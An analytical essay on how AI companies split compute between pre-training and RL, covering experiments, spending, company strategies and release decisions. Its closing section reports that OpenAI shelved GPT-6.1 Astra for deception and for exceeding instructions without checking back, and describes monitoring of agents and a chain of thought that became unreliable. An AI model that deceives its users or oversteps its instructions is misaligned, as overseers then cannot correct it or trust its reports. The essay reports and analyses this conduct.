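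**Time.** At the speed assumed above, pre-training the large model would occupy 20,000 chips for nearly four months. More chips would shorten that run, but they help less with RL on long tasks, because the tokens of a rollout are generated one after another. At 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 400,000 tokens takes over two hours, so a thousand updates that each wait for new rollouts would take about three months on any number of chips. Overlapping generation and training reduces the delay. Still, a company that already has a good base model can improve it with a few weeks of RL, whereas a new base model needs pre-training and then RL before customers see any benefit. Competition therefore tends to push spending toward RL in the short term.

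**Diminishing returns.** The sensible split depends on what the next FLOP would add on each side. Suppose every tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds a points of ability and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points, and suppose the two gains simply add up. The best share for RL is then

RL share = b / (a + b)

The RL-heavy plan spends 75 per cent of compute on RL, which is right only if a tenfold increase in RL helps three times as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. Ord roughly estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. On that estimate, a tenfold increase in pre-training would help three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, so RL should get 25 per cent.

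Neither a nor b stays fixed for long. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. When a company learns how to get more from either pre-training or RL, it has reason to move compute there.

### How the base model changes the return on RL

The formula for the RL share wrongly treats the gains from pre-training and RL as independent, and any division of ability between the two is artificial. If the same RL achieves more on a better base model, some of the credit for RL's gains belongs to pre-training, which fits Pachocki's view of where a model's intelligence comes from.

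I think this is right about credit but not about budgets. A chip can't be used for pre-training while it is producing rollouts, so the company has to choose how to use it, and researchers can measure how that choice affects the final model.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess, where they could control the training data and check every move. They pre-trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them on worked examples of reasoning about positions. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct. They ran 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, and summarised the results in a formula:

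success rate = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

L is the pre-training loss, T is the number of pre-training tokens, C is RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. A lower loss raises the success rate at C_ref, through f, and pre-training on more tokens increases g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. As RL compute increased, the correlation between models' rankings by loss and by success after RL rose from 0.93 to 0.99, so pre-training loss became a better predictor of how models ranked after RL.

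They then used the formula to search for the best split. RL's best share of total compute rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter model. With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pre-training, because RL achieved little on a weak base model. As budgets grew, pre-training had diminishing returns, so more of the compute should go to RL.

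In the example above, a 28 per cent share would allow for a model with 288 billion active parameters, trained on the same 20 trillion tokens, followed by about 5.8 trillion RL tokens. That is much closer to the large-model plan than to the RL-heavy one. But the largest budgets in the search were almost 50,000 times smaller than this one, and solving a chess puzzle is a far shorter task than a day of programming. Shen and colleagues also looked only for the strongest model, and including the cost of serving it would favour a smaller network. The agreement with the 25 per cent from Ord's estimates is therefore mostly luck.

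They partly repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Across versions pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, those with longer pre-training again improved faster during RL and performed better after it. This makes it less likely that the interaction is peculiar to chess, though it doesn't confirm the best split of compute between pre-training and RL.

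The right split also depends on what RL does to a model. If RL mainly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it was already likely to give, new abilities have to come from pre-training, but if it can find new solutions, using more compute for RL makes more sense. Shen and colleagues saw some of both. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to make. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

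RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but in the larger models it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. More pre-training often improved the 16-attempt success rate more than RL did. A company whose customers can easily check 16 answers may therefore want more pre-training than one whose customers need the first answer to be right.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a good starting point matters so much. In its mathematical model, a simplified learner makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are correct. With six decisions, a learner that is right 60 per cent of the time on each decision earns a reward in about 5 per cent of attempts, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time earns a reward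 in 26 per cent. The stronger learner therefore gets over five times as much feedback for the same compute.

Pre-training also limits how good this learner can become, because later training can use only the features that pre-training found. Its final error falls with the square root of the amount of pre-training data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. In this model, the best share for RL can rise with the total budget over some ranges and fall over others. Shen and colleagues saw only a rise, but they tested a limited range of small budgets, so the rise may not continue at a frontier company's budget.

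The learner is far simpler than a language model, and its features stay fixed after pre-training, so some of pre-training's importance comes from the setup itself. The chess experiments don't have that restriction and still show a strong dependence on the base model. Together, the results from the learner and the chess experiments are good evidence against both a large base model with almost no RL and heavy RL on a weak base model, but weak evidence for any exact percentage.

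The shares for some real models have been well below the 20 to 28 per cent from the chess study. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5 per cent as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than 5 per cent at launch. A shortage of good tasks could explain these low shares even if more RL would have been worth the compute.

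### Experiments and other research

The final training run is also a small part of what a company spends on research. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs, including post-training, with total spending on research compute at three companies. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come partly from documents they filed before selling shares in January 2026.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
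|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest goes to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Before a large run, a company also does smaller trial runs to check whether its recipe will work at full size. Epoch AI excludes these from its estimate for OpenAI's final runs.

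The shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent, although that figure is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes work on those models. The table also compares spending rather than FLOPs. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs or while researchers fix errors, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOPs than of the spending.

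Even so, the pattern holds at companies of very different sizes, and it changes how to read the two-plan example. If a final run takes a tenth of the research budget, doubling the run adds only about 10 per cent to the total. The price of a bigger run may therefore deter a company less than the months it would occupy the best cluster or the expense of serving the resulting model.

Research spending can also rise while the final training run shrinks. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

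Companies spend so much on experiments because researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them, and some ideas that help a small model fail on a large one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In the equation Tadepalli uses, doubling research compute with the same staff speeds up progress by about 37 per cent, and doubling labour, whether human or AI, with the same compute speeds it up by about 46 per cent. As AI agents do more of the research, they produce more ideas to test, which gives a company reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses this point to question METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Counting the extra research compute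 that Anthropic had reason to add brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli says this result doesn't depend on the particular equation.

Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing suggests that it also uses most of its compute for research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, of which an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

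Anthropic also estimated that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety work and about 12 per cent to research carried out by AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures don't show how much went to pre-training and how much to RL, because either category could include both. An AI agent, for example, could be testing a new data mixture or a new RL environment.

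## What the leading developers have chosen, and why

The leading American developers don't publish how they split their compute between pre-training and RL, but their announcements, technical reports and test scores show which one each has favored. Most have changed direction at least once since 2024.

### OpenAI

OpenAI turned to reasoning models when larger base models seemed to be delivering smaller gains. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pre-training was "hitting a wall" and that the major companies were looking to reasoning instead. The first reasoning models brought faster gains. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's score on the public capabilities index rose by 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, after rising by less than 10 in the 26 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

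OpenAI also tried a much larger base model. When it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that train and run its models, so only its highest-paying subscribers got access at first. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. Six months later it charged $10 for GPT-5, which was trained with less compute and scored 13 points higher. After these results, the case for another giant base model was weak.

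OpenAI's customers strengthened the case for small models. Krim (2026), in *Le jour où OpenAI et Anthropic ont divergé*, likens OpenAI to Facebook because it gathers users' attention and personal context and earns money from them through advertising or tokens. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that most of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every day pay nothing. A small model that can reason at length suits these users because OpenAI spends heavily only on the hard questions.

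Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a December 2025 podcast interview that two years of heavy investment in reasoning had weakened the company's pre-training, and that he and the chief scientist had spent the previous six months rebuilding it. This is good evidence, because an executive has little reason to invent a weakness in his own department. It also fits gw's view that a backlog of improvements caused the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss that began with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

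Scarce chips, the expense of serving models and a weakened pre-training effort explain this delay better than OpenAI's beliefs about intelligence, which hardly changed. Pachocki argued in November 2026 that progress in AI depends on training better predictors, but Weights & Biases reports that the GPT-4.5 team already held that view in early 2025. The team treated pre-training as a form of compression and drew on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data. OpenAI then spent most of 2025 improving its models by means other than pre-training.

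The choice also reflected what researchers found exciting. Raschka says pre-training never plateaued but was "boring", while RL and harnesses attracted most of the attention. GPT-4.5 supports the first claim, since its loss improved when OpenAI made the model larger. Scaling up pre-training still worked in 2025, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to make a better product.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sells mainly to programmers and businesses. Krim says it aims to replace, or at least shrink, the service and engineering firms that companies hire for their computer systems. The newsletter article *Scale vs. Efficiency* reports that by late 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

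Coding is an especially good area for investment in long tasks because tests can check much of the work and customers will pay for a project that a model finishes without help. Anthropic's researchers also write code, so a better coding product can help them develop its successor faster.

Anthropic has advertised savings per task as well as higher scores. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that the model at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result on a software benchmark with 76 per cent fewer output tokens. Opus cost $25 per million output tokens and Sonnet cost $15, so the output for the same work cost 60 per cent less with Opus, even though each token cost two-thirds more.

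Anthropic also claims to train more efficiently than its rivals. Its president, Daniela Amodei, described the approach to CNBC as "Do more with less" and said the company had always had a fraction of its competitors' compute and capital. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than 10^26 FLOPs is consistent with the efficiency claim.

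These are the company's own statements, and the last two concern single training runs. Anthropic's total spending was no longer small by 2026. The estimates from its filing discussed earlier imply that it spent at least $6 billion on research compute in the first half of that year, while OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion in all of 2025. Because the years differ, the comparison can't show which company was more efficient.

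Anthropic had also begun to build larger models. In March 2026, *Fortune* reported on a leaked draft announcement of a new class of Claude model that was larger than Opus and very expensive to run. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners the first of these, Mythos Preview, at $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. The Fable models that followed show how quickly the company now switches between routes. According to figures reported by 机器之心, the AECI score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss barely changed, so the gain came mostly from work after pre-training. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 4.8 points and loss fell more than five times as far, so a better base model probably contributed much of that gain.

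A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) similarly takes the matching loss of two larger models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, as a sign that Anthropic trained both from the same base model. The commenter also thinks that Anthropic gave its smaller models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, their own RL, because the company compared them with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as similarly trained models. That inference is weaker because, as the commenter notes, Anthropic could instead have distilled all four from a still larger model.

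Dario Amodei's stated beliefs favour neither route. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said he had believed since 2017 that progress comes mainly from compute, plenty of good data, long training and an objective that can be scaled up. He counts both next-token prediction and RL as suitable objectives, and said that RL was showing the same steady gains with scale that pre-training had shown. A company with this view can move compute to whichever stage currently produces larger gains.

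### Revenue and computing contracts

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be pursuing opposite strategies. *Scale vs. Efficiency* contrasted OpenAI's roughly $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals over eight years with Anthropic's algorithmic improvements and flexible cloud contracts. Parekh's November figures for the two companies look much more alike.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
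| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $20 billion (projected) | $9 billion (expected) |
| Annualised revenue, November 2026 | heading for about $70 billion | $81 billion |
| Computing commitments, November 2026 | about $750 billion | about $895 billion |
| Commitments divided by annualised revenue | about 11 | about 11 |

Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing. *Fortune* reported from it in November that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, totaled about $895 billion. OpenAI was still private, so its figures are less certain. The fall from $1.4 trillion to $750 billion may also partly reflect a difference in definitions. The five deals named in *Scale vs. Efficiency* total only $778 billion.

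Contracts of this size affect which training route a company chooses. A company that has already agreed to pay for a data centre saves little by leaving its chips idle, so another large run costs it less than the market price of the compute. But the run takes chips away from other uses, such as RL or serving paying customers, which matters a lot when chips are scarce.

The scarcity has directly affected Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. In the February interview, Amodei had said he was wary of ordering too much compute in advance because a company that counted on continued explosive growth could go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late. That caution may be why Anthropic needed the short-term contracts. The contracts also give the company a strong reason to reduce the compute it uses per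 task, because each saving frees chips that it would otherwise have to rent at a high price.

The focus on coding also brought faster revenue growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about ninefold between the end of 2025 and November 2026, while OpenAI's grew about three and a half times. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to compete harder for long business tasks, and Anthropic could afford larger base models.

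### Two speed-ups, a year apart

The lead in model ability also changed hands. The frontier score on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and nostalgebraist (2024) proposed a simple explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the change came from OpenAI. OpenAI then overtook its rivals, so for a while its trend and the industry's were almost the same.

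Anthropic's scores showed no such break in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it was also faster afterwards, and it caught up and took the lead.

On this account, each company has sped up only once, so the frontier moves about twice as fast as it did before 2024, not four times as fast. Large-scale RL for reasoning could explain both speedups. OpenAI began using it in 2024, and Anthropic may have done so about a year later. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help its researchers, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

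Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 support the part about 2024. OpenAI gained about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and about 15 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic gained about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 14 from there to Claude Opus 4.5. The early scores are very uncertain (the interval for Claude 2 runs from 106 to 125.5), so the exact ratios are unreliable. But OpenAI's rate of improvement rose sharply, while Anthropic's rose much less over the same period.

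The later break is also roughly the right size. Anthropic's own index rose about 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts METR's more recent trend for Anthropic at 29 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate.

Amodei's January 2025 essay also helps nostalgebraist's case. He wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that raising the spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to reach hundreds of millions. If so, Anthropic's large-scale RL was still to come. But its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out the following month, well before the break, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if the scale of RL matters more than its first use.

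The account omits a difference between the two breaks. OpenAI's loss was flat when its scores began rising faster in 2024, but Anthropic's loss fell by about a tenth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, a period that includes its break. Some of Anthropic's speed-up may therefore have come from a better base model.

dprkay suspects that the larger models made much of the difference. After redrawing METR's chart, dprkay found that the data fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The steeper slope could come from Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with a faster trend. It resembles what happened at OpenAI, which gained 14 points between GPT-4o and o1 and then about 10 in the following year.

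The rival view attributes most of the acceleration to AI help with research. METR does so in its estimate for Anthropic, though Tadepalli attributes part of the acceleration to extra research compute. In the equation Tadepalli used, research labour has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of software progress if compute stays fixed. AI agents could add that much labour, but they would have to do much more than reduce the typing researchers do.

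Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI help had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI, whose models are not far behind, should also show a large effect, unless it uses AI in research very differently. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI tokens about tenfold since July. Code per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher hardly grew.

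The flat number of experiments doesn't rule out faster research, because chips limit how many experiments a company can run and an agent can speed up research by choosing better ones. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI reads OpenAI's earlier figures more cautiously. Researchers' spending on the coding agent Codex was doubling every month, which suggests they found it valuable, although some of the growth may have replaced unrecorded use of ChatGPT. Denain didn't regard the published data as strong evidence that progress would soon sustain itself.

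RL is by far the best explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024. Anthropic's break probably has several causes, including more RL, larger base models, more research compute and some help from AI. The public data can't show how much each contributed. nostalgebraist's argument is a good reason not to attribute the whole break to AI help, but it doesn't show that the help was small.

The next few models should help distinguish between the two explanations. If a one-off increase in RL caused the break, the pace should be steady afterwards, whereas if growing help from AI caused it, the pace should keep rising at both companies. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 AECI points from August to November, or about 42 a year, faster than METR's trend of 29. Three models over three months are too few to establish a further acceleration, but they slightly favour growing help from AI as the explanation.

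### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has said more clearly than most that it pursues both routes. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training. He said the gain from better pre-training was as large as any the team had seen, and that there was still a great deal to discover in post-training.

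Gemini's scores rose in two large steps in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, scored nearly 9 points more than Gemini 2.0 Pro had two months earlier. Google's technical report on the 2.5 models says Google had increased the compute for RL, though Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training was still small compared with pre-training. Gemini 3 Pro then gained another 8 points over the June version of 2.5 Pro and ended the year at the top of Epoch AI's table. Both steps may have combined a better base model with more RL, so the scores can't confirm Vinyals's account of how much each contributed.

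Google has more ways than most developers to recover the cost of a large base model, because it designs its own chips and puts AI into search and other products that people use for free. The Gemini 2.5 report says that Google distils its smaller models from larger ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model released a month after Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about a point lower. Because Google can pass so much ability on to a cheaper model, it has less reason to choose between a strong base model and low running costs.

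Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that the industry must push scaling to the maximum because it will be at least a key component of artificial general intelligence. He also thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google had not published its models' pre-training loss by 5 December 2026, so outsiders couldn't check how steadily its base models had improved.

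### xAI and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the boldest public bet on RL. Its announcement of Grok 4 in July 2025 said that it had scaled up next-token prediction for Grok 3, and then used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL at the scale of pre-training. It also said that it had made training six times as compute-efficient and collected checkable tasks from many fields beyond mathematics and coding.

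Musk later said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with three trillion parameters, so comparing them is unusually informative about the effect of RL. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI, against 138.7 for Grok 3 without its reasoning mode. That gain of nearly 9 points is smaller than the 14 points between GPT-4o and o1, although xAI almost certainly used much more RL than OpenAI did for o1. Diminishing returns or a weaker training recipe could explain the difference. Musk's plan to give Grok 5 six trillion parameters suggests that even xAI saw a limit to what RL could add to the same base.

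xAI's resources made the experiment easier. It had built an enormous cluster very quickly and had fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Google, so it could leave more of its chips to training.

Meta instead started with pre-training scale. For its Llama 4 models of April 2025, it trained a teacher model called Behemoth with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token. It distilled Behemoth into Maverick, which has only 17 billion active parameters, and never released the teacher. Maverick scored 132.7, almost 10 points below o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Meta had no reasoning model to compete with o1.

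Meta responded in mid-2025 by setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals at very high pay. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta said that its new pre-training recipe could reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute, and that ability rose predictably with more RL. Meta also penalised long reasoning during RL, and after a while the model learned to solve problems with fewer tokens. The new researchers brought experience with these methods that the company had lacked, and Meta's approach soon resembled its rivals'.

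### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Chinese developers that release their weights have published far more about their training. DeepSeek's figures show its shift towards RL. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) lists 2.788 million hours of chip time, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2 per cent. DeepSeek then used about 147,000 hours, or about 5 per cent of V3's total, to turn that base model into the reasoning model R1. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training.

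The V3.2 report also explains why RL was not enough. DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute, and that it needed more tokens than a model like Gemini 3 Pro to produce work of the same quality. The company planned to scale up pre-training to close the knowledge gap. V4 Pro, from April 2026, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, nearly three times as much compute as V3 but less than a tenth of 10^26.

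American export rules kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version with slower connections between chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. DeepSeek therefore focused much of its research on getting more from each chip. Its V2 model, for example, compressed the record of earlier text, which took up 93 per cent less memory than in the company's previous large model. This saving matters most on long tasks, where the record can fill a chip's memory.

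Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, explains in its *Kimi K2* report (2025) why it accepted a slightly higher loss to make long tasks more efficient. Attention runs in parallel parts called heads. Moonshot found that doubling the number of heads from 64 to 128 would lower the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, but would increase the compute for running the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83 per cent. The company kept 64, though a developer interested only in the best base model might well have chosen 128.

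Moonshot then trained the same base model further for long tasks. The result, Kimi K2 Thinking, was released in November 2025 and could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Moonshot also trained it to run with four-bit weights, which roughly doubled its speed. Its ECI score of 145.1 was nearly 5 points higher than K2's and a little below that of o3, which OpenAI had released almost seven months earlier.

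Low prices also give developers a reason to focus on efficiency. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a developer that charges much more than the cost of serving its model will lose customers to other hosts. It can't easily recover the cost of a large base model by charging a high price per token, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-4.5. It can still compete by making the model cheap to run, which also helps if it is short of chips to serve its own customers.

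### How far the companies diverge

The dates suggest that the developers have mostly taken the same two steps at different times.

| Company | RL-trained reasoning model | Later advance in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, September 2024 | GPT-5.3, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | V4 Pro, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
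| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 3 reasoning mode, February 2025 | Grok 5, announced November 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |

The table is simplified, because companies also improved base models between these dates and kept increasing RL after them. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI bet on scale and Anthropic on efficiency. OpenAI was the first to get large gains from a base model that had barely improved, and Anthropic went on to train a class of models so large that it charged five times the price of Opus for them.

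Imitation explains part of the pattern. OpenAI's o1 showed other companies that RL on reasoning worked, and DeepSeek published a method for it four months later. Researchers also carry knowledge between companies, as Meta's hiring shows. Once many companies have made the easy early gains from RL, each has the same reason to look for the next gains in pre-training.

Parekh reports that by November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on the ECI and had the same list price. Kaplan and Pachocki publicly disagree about how well loss measures progress, but both companies were lowering their loss and expanding RL at the same time. When Anthropic decided on 30 November to slow down, it postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which shows that it had planned a new base model.

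The differences that remain come mostly from customers and chips. OpenAI has to answer an enormous number of short questions cheaply, many of them for free, while more of Anthropic's income depends on long jobs that a business would otherwise give to an engineer. Krim's count of 44 product features shows that even this gap has narrowed, since OpenAI was first with 14 of the 18 that appeared before 2025 but only 14 of the 26 since. OpenAI still offers many more consumer products, such as shopping, a video network and advertising, which give it a stronger reason to keep a small, cheap model alongside its best one.

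Chinese open-weight developers differ more from the American companies because they face a shortage of advanced chips that they can't fix just by spending more. DeepSeek's plan to scale up pre-training shows that it wanted a larger run and had gone without one. With a better supply of chips, it would probably make choices closer to those of the American companies.

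## How the choice affects what gets released

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered some of their strongest models only to selected customers and kept others for their own staff. When a company holds back a very large new base model, the reason is more likely to be the model's dangerous abilities or the cost of serving it. Companies usually hold back a more capable agent because of how it behaves when nobody supervises each step.

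### From a finished run to a decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer system. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the model had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation, tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also encrypted saved copies of the weights and monitored everything the model did, including its chain of thought.

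Internal use exposes faults that tests miss, and it is also valuable in itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as writing that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders couldn't use it, and that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by about six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. Sottiaux has a product to promote, but if he is even partly right, a company that delays a release makes up for some of the lost sales because its own staff can keep using the model.

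The company also tests whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance through a cyberattack, and whether users can get around its safeguards. It then has to work out whether it has enough chips to serve the model at a price customers will pay. It can release the model to everyone, restrict it to selected customers, use it to train a smaller model by distillation, as Meta did with Behemoth, or not release it.

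Tests for dangerous abilities matter most for a new base model, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. Testers have to search widely, including in fields where the previous model was harmless. Serving cost also matters more if the new base model is larger.

When a company builds a more capable agent on the same base model, the cost per token hardly changes, and testers already know roughly what the model knows. It is harder to find out what the agent does over several hours with access to real systems. Serious misconduct may be rare, so finding it takes many long tests. If an agent oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000, a company that runs 200 test tasks has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no violations. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, enough to expect 54 violations at that rate.

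Agents also need supervision after release. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's task involves tools, and says this takes significant compute. A monitor that reads every token once would add about 10 per cent to the computation if it had a tenth of the agent's active parameters, and would roughly double it if it were as large as the agent. Customers may therefore save less from better long-task efficiency than they would expect from token counts.

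### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after two months of trouble with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios also reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that the model found two previously unknown software flaws during testing and combined them. OpenAI also paused some frontier training after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The incident happened during testing with production safeguards switched off.

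In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Its release schedule stayed close to OpenAI's, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had suggested that the two companies' disagreement could put them on different schedules. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while OpenAI released new Astra models in September and November.

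GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release in which organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. The strongest cyber abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. The Critical rating therefore delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it.

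Most of OpenAI's alignment results for GPT-6 Astra were good. In simulated coding tasks, monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model used for comparison. But the new model's chain of thought had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, particularly at tasks done without human help. On 28 September, after the *Journal* reported the cancellation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the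 model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions.

These faults are worse in combination. When an agent exceeds its instructions, its user can undo the damage and correct it if it reports accurately what it did, but may not find out if it gives a false account. The faults also matter most in the unassisted work at which GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be better, because a chatbot with the same tendencies would have far fewer chances to act on them.

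OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Sol's release suggests that the company didn't regard everything in the 6.1 generation as unsafe. Sol may have behaved better in the tests, or it may have had some of the same tendencies but been less able to do damage. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI accepted tendencies in a weaker agent that had led it to hold back a stronger one. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

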